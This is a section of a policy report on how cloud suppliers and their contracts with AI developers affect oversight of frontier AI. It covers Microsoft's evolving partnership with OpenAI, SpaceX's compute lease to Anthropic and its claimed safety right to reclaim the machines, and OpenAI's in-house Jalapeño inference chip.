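In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and use no other. According to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), changes to OpenAI's public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built solely for OpenAI.

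Microsoft invested more in 2021, another $10 billion in January 2023 and reportedly $750 million in October 2024, bringing its total investment to nearly $14 billion. OpenAI had committed to spending heavily on Azure, so a large share of this money came back to Microsoft. FTC staff call this "circular spending".

The 2023 contract gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, which OpenAI could also use, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a UK merger decision. But OpenAI kept the exclusive rights to any artificial general intelligence (AGI) it developed. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks.

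The companies then loosened these terms in three steps.

| Date | Computing for research and training | Sales through OpenAI's API | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Azure only | Azure only | Exclusive, except for AGI |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI may build some elsewhere | Azure only | Exclusive, except for AGI |
| October 2025 | Any cloud | Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Exclusive until AGI; lasts to 2032 |
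| April 2026 | Any cloud | Any cloud | Non-exclusive; lasts to 2032 |

The October 2025 agreement accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in the new company at about $135 billion, or roughly 27%. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

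Amazon's deal with OpenAI led to the last change. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, AWS. AWS also became the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

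Microsoft feared that OpenAI's plan to sell products through AWS would breach the Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) reports that Microsoft complained but took no legal action. The two companies amended their agreement on 27 April. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products normally appear on Azure first (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

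### The clause about artificial general intelligence

Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent expert panel would have had to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, along with Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

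The panel would have given outsiders an independent judgement of a model's abilities, which the California and New York laws do not provide. But it would have acted only after OpenAI made a declaration, and its purpose was to settle a commercial question. Microsoft's announcement gave it no power to halt or restrict a model.

The April 2026 amendment made the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and both The Decoder and Foley report that the AGI clause is gone. The change probably weakened oversight only slightly. It removed a possible outside check, but also OpenAI's financial reason to exaggerate its progress and Microsoft's reason to play it down.

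Under the October agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft's models would be subject to limits on compute. Microsoft said only that these limits were much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. A private contract can therefore contain a compute threshold, but a regulator can't use one that the companies keep secret.

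### What Microsoft did with its access

The joint Deployment Safety Board is the clearest evidence that Microsoft reviewed OpenAI's models for safety. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft said the companies had established the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including through adversarial testing. By then, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own safety review before releasing a product that used one of these models.

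This was a more informed check than billing records could provide, because the reviewers considered what a model could do. But Microsoft's description of the board doesn't list its members, its capability thresholds, or any release the board delayed or blocked. The reviews also took place before release, and OpenAI might already have been using the model internally by then.

Some evidence suggests that the companies did not always follow the process. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, which draws on insiders' accounts. According to the extract, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told its directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the board had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors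 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. If this is right, Microsoft bypassed the board through which it was supposed to help check OpenAI's releases.

It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. Neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions it. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board of directors in July 2024, a spokesperson promised regular meetings with stakeholders, including on safety and security. In an update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) describes two internal bodies, a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the company's leaders and a committee of directors that oversees major releases.

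There is also little information about Microsoft's access to the models. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work. But only a few Microsoft teams could see the models' code and weights, according to an agency report in the Lokmat Times. A forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, infers that Microsoft did not receive every model immediately, because its Bing chatbot launched without the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already refined using human feedback. The post also criticizes both companies for not explaining what access Microsoft had.

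Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to the models' architecture and weights, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. Until 2030 or the verification of AGI, it also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use. On paper, this was far more than California or New York can obtain from a developer. But these were rights to use the technology, and Microsoft's announcement mentions no duty to inspect it for dangers or report them to anyone. The April 2026 announcement covers only "models and products", so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has rights to the research.

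The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. Microsoft also had some influence over OpenAI's deals with other companies. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA removed many details from its published decision, including how Microsoft applied pressure. None of the remaining examples shows Microsoft restricting OpenAI's computing or releases for safety reasons.

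Microsoft's best-known intervention helped reverse a decision by the directors who oversaw OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any who wanted to come. By the evening of 21 November OpenAI had announced that Altman would return and that new directors would replace most of the old ones.

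The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. It also found that OpenAI's executives and staff had played important parts, and that Microsoft did not have a decisive say in choosing the new directors. Microsoft's computing power and its licence to OpenAI's technology would have let OpenAI's researchers continue much of their work elsewhere, which made their threat to leave more credible. An ordinary cloud supplier could have offered them jobs and computing power, but not the rights to that technology.

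### What the competition authorities found

The CMA opened its investigation the next month. UK merger law distinguishes three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, the ability to control that policy, and ownership of a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal when a firm first gains material influence or moves to a higher level.

Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not thought the original investment worth investigating, because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK at the time, and it was now too late to investigate it. The CMA had also decided against investigating the January 2023 agreement, because Microsoft's influence had not changed. It could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had since gained control of OpenAI's policy.

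In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI, but not control. OpenAI had found new investors, made its own deals and begun to obtain computing power from companies other than Microsoft. The CMA gave particular weight to the looser terms of January 2025. Because it found no control, it had no jurisdiction and reached no conclusion about harm to competition. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the inquiry took 15 months and that important parts of the partnership changed during that time. If an authority judges such a partnership by its current terms, the companies may rewrite those terms before it decides.

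The inquiry also shows how much an outsider can learn when the supplier and the developer are separate companies. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024, at about the time the companies were renegotiating their computing arrangements, OpenAI gave a different account, which described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and how Microsoft had used that position. The CMA could compare both accounts with internal documents from each company. However, OpenAI changed its account only when its commercial interests had begun to diverge from Microsoft's.

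In the US, the FTC's staff report examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to provide documents. In at least one partnership, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends, and another valued its partnership as a guide to AI's computing needs years ahead. A safety regulator would find such forecasts useful because they could show that a developer was preparing for a much larger training run.

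The staff identified three possible problems for competition. Cloud companies might favour their partners when computing power was scarce, developers might find it hard to leave, and cloud companies might use confidential information to build rival models. But the report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and it did not identify the companies in many examples, so most cannot be attributed to Microsoft. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's article, called the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration.

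The FTC is also investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of the market for business computing. In late 2024 it demanded information about Microsoft's AI operations going back to 2016, including training costs and shortages of computing power. Some of its questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. By February 2026 the agency had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's rivals, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It asked them about software licences that make Microsoft's products harder to use on other clouds, and about Microsoft's bundling of AI with Windows and Office. These questions concern Microsoft's treatment of customers and competitors, so the answers may reveal little about the safety of OpenAI's models.

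### One supplier or several

The end of exclusivity clearly helped competition, because other cloud companies can now sell OpenAI's models. Its effect on oversight is more mixed.

| Question | Exclusive period, to January 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see? | Microsoft saw OpenAI's cloud use as a whole, and a few of its teams saw weights and code | Each supplier sees the work on its own machines; Microsoft keeps a licence to the models |
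| Who can check? | Microsoft could compare OpenAI's statements with its own bills, and the joint board reviewed some models | A regulator would need records from several suppliers; the joint board may no longer meet |
| Who can stop? | Microsoft could have halted almost everything | Each supplier can halt only the work it hosts |
| Whose interest does the power serve? | Microsoft's, as supplier, investor, licensee and competitor | Each supplier's; Microsoft and Amazon are also investors and competitors |

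No supplier now sees all of OpenAI's computing, and in one view this has weakened oversight. That is true for the total, but less so for a single training run, because a company that hosts the entire run can still estimate its size. It cannot see how much computing OpenAI uses elsewhere for experiments, internal work and serving customers. A regulator could add up the bills if it had the legal power to demand them and knew who all the suppliers were.

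Microsoft's power to stop OpenAI has weakened more. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI seems to have needed well over a year to move to Azure. It now has contracted capacity from other companies and is developing its own data centres. If Microsoft suspended service, it would still be very disruptive, but OpenAI could keep some of its work going and move more of it elsewhere.

The opposing view is that little has been lost, because a sole supplier with so much money at stake would never have stopped OpenAI. The figures support this more strongly for 2026 than for the exclusive period, when OpenAI was probably a small customer by Microsoft's standards. In 2024 OpenAI's revenue was about $3.5 billion and Microsoft's was about $245 billion, though OpenAI could also spend investors' money on Azure. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and its own products, many of which used OpenAI's models, gave it stronger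 reasons to keep OpenAI running than OpenAI's cloud spending did.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to an article on Microsoft's annual report (Prior, 2026). At the end of that June, OpenAI had $6.0 billion in unpaid bills from Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the following quarter, about 11% of the total. At that rate, suspending OpenAI for 30 days would put about $3.3 billion in revenue at risk.

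Microsoft could recover some of this by renting the machines to others. One cloud company in the FTC's study expected to resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner defaulted. But this would not protect the value of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI. At the October 2025 valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft $13.5 billion on paper, about four times the month's lost revenue. Microsoft therefore has less power to stop OpenAI than it once did, and more financial reason not to.

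Amazon has a similar conflict of interest, since it invests in OpenAI and stands to receive many billions of dollars from it. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it would recover some of its losses if OpenAI's customers switched to Claude. Microsoft has also become more of a competitor, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes it as free to compete directly with OpenAI. Both suppliers now have more to gain from OpenAI's difficulties than Microsoft did in 2019, and OpenAI has more reason to keep its plans from them.

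On the published evidence, OpenAI's move to several clouds weakened a power that Microsoft had never visibly used for safety. The greater loss is that a government can no longer demand nearly complete records of OpenAI's computing from one company, as it could have before 2025. A government could recover most of that information by requiring every cloud company to report its largest customers' use in the same form, and OpenAI to report separately on any data centres it ran itself.

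## SpaceX and Anthropic: renting computing power from a rival

SpaceX was already competing with Anthropic when it became one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, whereas Microsoft invested in OpenAI before becoming its competitor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had taken over xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, along with xAI's data centres around Memphis. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity.

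Anthropic was short of computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80 times a year in early 2026, but the company had planned for ten, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had more computing power than it could use. Axios cites a report that SpaceX was using only 11% of its chips' potential. Constantin (2026) adds in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that slow connections and mismatched chips had made it hard to link Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres. Anthropic immediately used the new capacity to raise its customers' usage limits, so the lease's first effect on competition was good.

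### The terms and how they changed

SpaceX had to disclose the terms of the deal because it was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By then the deal also covered part of the newer Colossus 2, bringing the total to about 325,000 GPUs.

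About a week later, Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* points out that six months' rent is at most $7.5 billion, compared with $45 billion for three years. Musk promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight. Campbell's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period* reports that SpaceX's prospectus did not mention the 180-day guarantee and that the company later updated the prospectus.

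The companies have since enlarged the deal and pushed back the earliest exit date. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares the terms SpaceX filed in June with those Anthropic filed in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion after full delivery, expected in December |
| Total if the lease runs its full term | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
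| First chance to give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end | About November 2026 | April and May 2027 |

Reports in November suggested that Anthropic might stop renting SpaceX's compute in mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take it back but expected the opposite, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (凤凰网, 2026).

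The contract is not public. In late May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract. SpaceX replied that it didn't have to, because its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic. It said that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". By the third quarter a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue.

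### The claimed right to reclaim the compute

Within a day of the announcement, Musk claimed on X that SpaceX was entitled to take back its machines if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the press release contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. This remains unclear, though the exit terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings consist of notice periods and do not mention safety.

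The statement does not define harm to humanity. It could mean a cyberattack that Claude carried out on its own, a customer's misuse of Claude, or an answer that Musk thought politically biased. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), presumes that Musk would decide what counts. SpaceX's directors would be a weak check on that decision, because Musk controls the board and only he can dismiss himself, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. Neither company has described a way for Anthropic to appeal.

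Musk's opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly. In February 2026 he called the company "evil" and "misanthropic". By May he had spent time with its senior staff to learn how they made Claude safe, and was "impressed". In July he promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). The May meetings were a kind of safety review, but Musk published no criteria or findings, so others cannot tell what would change his mind again.

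The statement's legal importance depends on the date. Until January 2027, SpaceX has no ordinary right to end the lease, so it would need a safety clause to end it lawfully. After that, it can give notice without needing a reason. If Anthropic sued over a properly given notice, a court would probably ask whether SpaceX had followed the contract and would not need to decide whether Claude was dangerous.

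A ninety-day notice period is also too long for a safety emergency. If a model were helping someone to attack a hospital network, it could continue for three months after SpaceX gave notice. But three months is quite a short time for a developer to find another 325,000 GPUs, so SpaceX could still use its known power to put commercial pressure on Anthropic.

### What a legitimate power to withdraw compute would need

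A cloud company that can stop a dangerous training run is useful, and Heim and colleagues' plan gives cloud companies that role. But when the supplier competes with the developer, the contract has to make it possible to tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

The contract would first have to list the events that justify a suspension, such as the theft of a model's weights, a critical incident that California law requires the developer to report, or a refusal to let agreed evaluators test a model. Both sides could then tell in advance what was forbidden. No list will cover every danger, so the contract might add a general clause for imminent serious harm, with a higher standard of proof.

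SpaceX would also need evidence, and its own usage records would supply little of it. Most would have to come from Anthropic's incident reports, outside evaluators such as METR, or the victims of an attack. Anthropic would need to see the evidence to respond to it.

Someone with no stake in the outcome would have to make the decision. This could be a regulator or a panel the companies appoint in advance. Microsoft and OpenAI have already agreed to use an expert panel for a commercial question, whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In an emergency, SpaceX could suspend the job first, as long as the panel reviewed the decision within a few days. SpaceX should normally stop only the dangerous job, because a fault in one experimental model does not justify cutting off every hospital and bank that uses Claude.

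The supplier should not profit from a suspension either. The contract could bar SpaceX from using the idle machines for Grok or renting them to others until the panel had ruled. Anthropic could pay its rent into an independent account in the meantime. SpaceX would receive the money if the panel upheld the suspension; otherwise Anthropic would get it back. A false alarm would then cost SpaceX about $100 million a day on the terms due in December. That might also make SpaceX hesitate over a real danger when the evidence was incomplete, which is a good reason for a regulator to have its own power to order a halt.

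### Would eviction pay?

In the Nvidia and Arm case, cutting off a rival was profitable if:

**d × R × m > U − F**

Here R is the yearly revenue that Anthropic would lose without SpaceX's machines, d is the share of that revenue that would move to SpaceX, and m is SpaceX's profit margin on those sales. U is SpaceX's yearly profit from the lease, and F is the profit it could recover by renting the machines to someone else. The companies have disclosed the rent, but the other values are assumptions.

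Under the June terms, the rent was $15 billion a year. If half of that was profit, SpaceX would lose $7.5 billion a year by ending the lease. Suppose that $10 billion of Anthropic's annual revenue depended on the site and that SpaceX would earn a 60% margin on any of it that moved to SpaceX. Even if all of it moved, SpaceX would gain only $6 billion, so ending the lease would lose money. If SpaceX recovered half the lost profit by renting the machines to someone else, its loss would fall to $3.75 billion. Ending the lease would then be profitable if more than 62.5% (3.75 ÷ 6) of the revenue moved to SpaceX.

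The rent has since risen to $3.1 billion a month, or $37.2 billion a year, so $10 billion now looks low for the revenue at stake. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, or $1.72 of revenue for each dollar spent. At that rate, SpaceX's machines would support about $64 billion of revenue a year. But Anthropic says its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable long-term compute, so a more cautious assumption is one dollar of revenue for each dollar of rent.

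| Assumption | Annual rent | Profit lost | Anthropic revenue at risk | Diversion needed without re-letting | Diversion needed if re-letting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June terms | $15 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | Impossible (125%) | 62.5% |
| December terms, $1 of revenue per $1 of rent | $37.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $37.2 billion | 83% | 42% |
| December terms, $1.72 of revenue per $1 of rent | $37.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $64 billion | 48% | 24% |

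The updated figures make evicting Anthropic look more attractive to SpaceX, but two of the assumptions probably overstate this. One is that half of the rent is profit. The true share may be higher, because SpaceX has already paid for the buildings and chips. Before the much higher rent became public, an analyst whom Roytburg quotes expected over $2.5 billion of cash profit on $3 billion to $4 billion of revenue. If 80% of the rent is profit, every diversion figure in the table becomes 1.6 times as high.

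The estimate of revenue at risk is probably also too high. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development. If it lost access to SpaceX's machines, it could move some of its research capacity to customers and keep most of its revenue for a while. The damage would come later, through a delay to its next model. The formula leaves out this delay, which could be worth a great deal to a rival.

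Diversion to SpaceX would probably be far below any figure in the table. The analyst estimated that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, so most customers who left Claude would probably go to OpenAI or Google. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Musk said in July that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's best. The coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX has bought, might attract some of Anthropic's programmers. Even so, 5% seems generous. In the last row of the table, 5% would bring SpaceX $1.9 billion a year, against $18.6 billion of lost profit.

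Whether evicting Anthropic would be profitable therefore depends mostly on re-letting the capacity. With 5% diversion, SpaceX would need to recover about 90% of the lost profit from other tenants. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find them, though it was arguing at the time that it did not depend on Anthropic. Other deals provide some support for its claim. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, according to 董's Chinese news report *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单*. That is roughly twice what Anthropic paid per GPU on the June terms, although Google's GPUs may be newer. A smaller developer, Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026).

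But these two tenants together pay about a third of what Anthropic will pay from December, and SpaceX would lose $1.55 billion in profit, at the assumed margin, for each month the machines sat idle. SpaceX will also need more tenants as it builds more capacity. Musk hopes to add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, compared with the 1.7 gigawatts that SpaceX had by the end of September.

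SpaceX could also use the machines for its own models. It cannot rent out a machine and use it at the same time, so it should compare F with V, the profit its models would earn from the extra capacity, and choose the larger. With 5% diversion and no re-letting, V would have to exceed $16.7 billion a year for using the machines itself to be more profitable. Nothing in Grok's present business supports such a figure, and Colossus 1 had already proved awkward for training Grok. In November Musk told staff that earnings per chip mattered more than benchmark scores (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). V could still rise suddenly if SpaceX came to believe that one more large training run would put it ahead.

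Evicting Anthropic would also hurt SpaceX in other ways. Google and Reflection AI would see how SpaceX treated a tenant that competed with it, and so would the satellite companies that compete with SpaceX and pay for its rockets. On these figures, SpaceX has little commercial reason to evict Anthropic to win its customers. In a severe shortage of computing power, though, SpaceX might lose very little by evicting Anthropic, so even a weak motive would be enough. SpaceX might also gain more by threatening eviction than by carrying it out. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic might accept a higher rent to avoid an interruption.

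### Pressure from the government

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how an outsider can pressure a developer through the companies around it for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the department's demands. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials keep a company's products out of defence work.

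The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled it unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

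That reasoning is awkward for oversight because a safety regulator would want a developer to be able to correct or withdraw a model that a customer is already using, and the court treated a similar ability as a danger. The designation at least rested on written laws, and judges independent of the Pentagon reviewed it. Anthropic has no comparable protection if Musk acts on his statement about reclaiming the computing power.

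Losing government customers directly reduces a developer's revenue, but officials could also apply pressure indirectly, through its suppliers. SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the federal government, and an official could quietly encourage one of them to stop serving Anthropic. Once the non-cancellable period ended, SpaceX could give notice without explaining why. No public evidence suggests that anyone has tried this. Anthropic announced its first agreement with SpaceX about ten weeks after Trump's order. Five days after the appeals ruling, IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report, put the lease's ceiling at $84.5 billion. By late October the figure was $120.5 billion.

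Even if Anthropic owned all its data centres, and nobody could put pressure on it through a company it rents from, federal agencies could still stop buying Claude and the government could still act against Anthropic directly. In June 2026 a US export order took Anthropic's two most capable models offline at 90 minutes' notice, according to Smalera (2026); owning the data centres would not have prevented this. Anthropic would also still need chips, electricity and building permits, all of which a government can influence.

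Owning its computing power also protects a developer from justified pressure. A provider could refuse to host a dangerous model, but it could not stop Anthropic from running one on its own site. Governments with direct legal powers can act without the provider's help, but those powers can be misused in the same way and need the same safeguards of stated criteria, evidence and independent review.

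### Who can see, check and stop Anthropic's computing?

SpaceX can see how many machines Anthropic uses, for how long and with how much electricity. Anthropic has more reason to hide everything else from SpaceX than from an ordinary cloud company. 董 cites a report by The Information that xAI spent months training a coding model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January, but some xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts. Under its own lease, Google keeps ownership of its models and data. Such a clause gives a customer grounds to sue but does not physically prevent the provider from looking at the customer's models and data.

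Cape Fear Advisors, an outside firm, noticed a match between Anthropic's and SpaceX's filings. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter without naming the supplier, and SpaceX reported $5.03 billion from its largest customer without naming the customer. Outsiders could not have made this useful check if Anthropic had owned the machines, because no second company would have had a sale to report.

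The filings show how much Anthropic paid but not what it did with the machines. At the rounded speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, 325,000 GPUs could perform about 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, ten times the threshold in California's law. Anthropic may have used most of the GPUs to serve customers or run small experiments. SpaceX's logs could help a regulator find out how they were used, but no federal rule requires SpaceX to report an American customer's training runs.

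SpaceX runs the machines, so it could switch them off today, though doing so would probably break the contract. If all of Anthropic's short-term compute came from SpaceX, the lease made up about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Losing it would hurt Anthropic badly but not stop it, because Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's machines. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so it could afford replacements if any were available. Willison notes that the gas turbines powering Colossus 1 at first ran without Clean Air Act permits, so environmental regulators might also be able to interrupt the work.

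SpaceX's power over Anthropic serves SpaceX's own interests, which are changing. Renting compute to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). As SpaceX becomes more of a supplier and less of a rival, it has less reason to harm Anthropic. It also has less reason to suspend Anthropic over a real danger, since doing so would put about a third of SpaceX's revenue at risk.

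The lease may end before a new law can make use of SpaceX's records. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, including chips it leases for dedicated facilities. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, AMD is due to supply the first gigawatt of a two-gigawatt order in the first half of 2027, just as Anthropic becomes free to leave the lease.

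## OpenAI and Anthropic: building their own chips and data centres

Anthropic's plan to replace its SpaceX lease is part of a wider move by developers to supply their own computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing chips and preparing their own data centres. Both programmes were still at an early stage at the end of 2026, so regulators had some time to decide which outside records they wanted to keep.

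### OpenAI's inference chip

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would design 10 gigawatts of accelerators with Broadcom, an American company that helps others turn chip designs into working products. The two companies signed a term sheet, which outlines a deal, for Broadcom to install racks of machines from the second half of 2026 until the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's first chip is rated at 700 watts. If cooling, networking and other equipment took half of the 10 gigawatts, the rest could run about seven million of these chips, more than 20 times as many as Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

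OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, appeared in June 2026 and is for inference, not training. OpenAI designed it, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica supplied the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). The partners took nine months from the initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Jon Peddie Research puts the time at roughly 16 months from a blank sheet in mid-2024, though the two figures may count from different starting points. OpenAI expected to install the first systems in late 2026, about two and a half years after the mid-2024 start.

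In August OpenAI tested Jalapeño against Nvidia's systems on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The last column of the table is calculated from the chips' rated power.

| Model | Nvidia system | Response time, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Jalapeño's output per kilowatt (Nvidia = 1) | Jalapeño's output per chip (Nvidia = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.0 and 1.8 seconds | 1.9 | 1.1 |
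| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 and 6.0 seconds | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.6 and 5.3 seconds | 1.5 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) argues that output per unit of power is a more useful standard than output per chip. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* accuses the company of some cherry-picking, and Jalapeño does produce less per chip than Nvidia's GB300. But OpenAI's measure is reasonable because electricity is scarce. SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño's output per megawatt also beat the published results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system.

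These figures matter to an inspector who estimates a data centre's work from its electricity use. An inspector who assumed Nvidia's efficiency at a site full of Jalapeño chips would underestimate peak output by between a third and almost a half. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's advantage is even larger on OpenAI's own frontier models, but only OpenAI can run that test, whereas many customers can measure an Nvidia chip.

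OpenAI's Jalapeño chip had little effect on oversight in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place that year. It was developing a second generation and planning a third, but it will keep using Nvidia's chips for both training and inference. Later generations of Jalapeño could still take over part of the training, because in reinforcement learning a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and producing those attempts is inference.

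OpenAI's chief financial officer describes the company's strategy in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* as "one integrated system" running from data centres and chips to products and devices (Friar, 2026).

### Anthropic's plans

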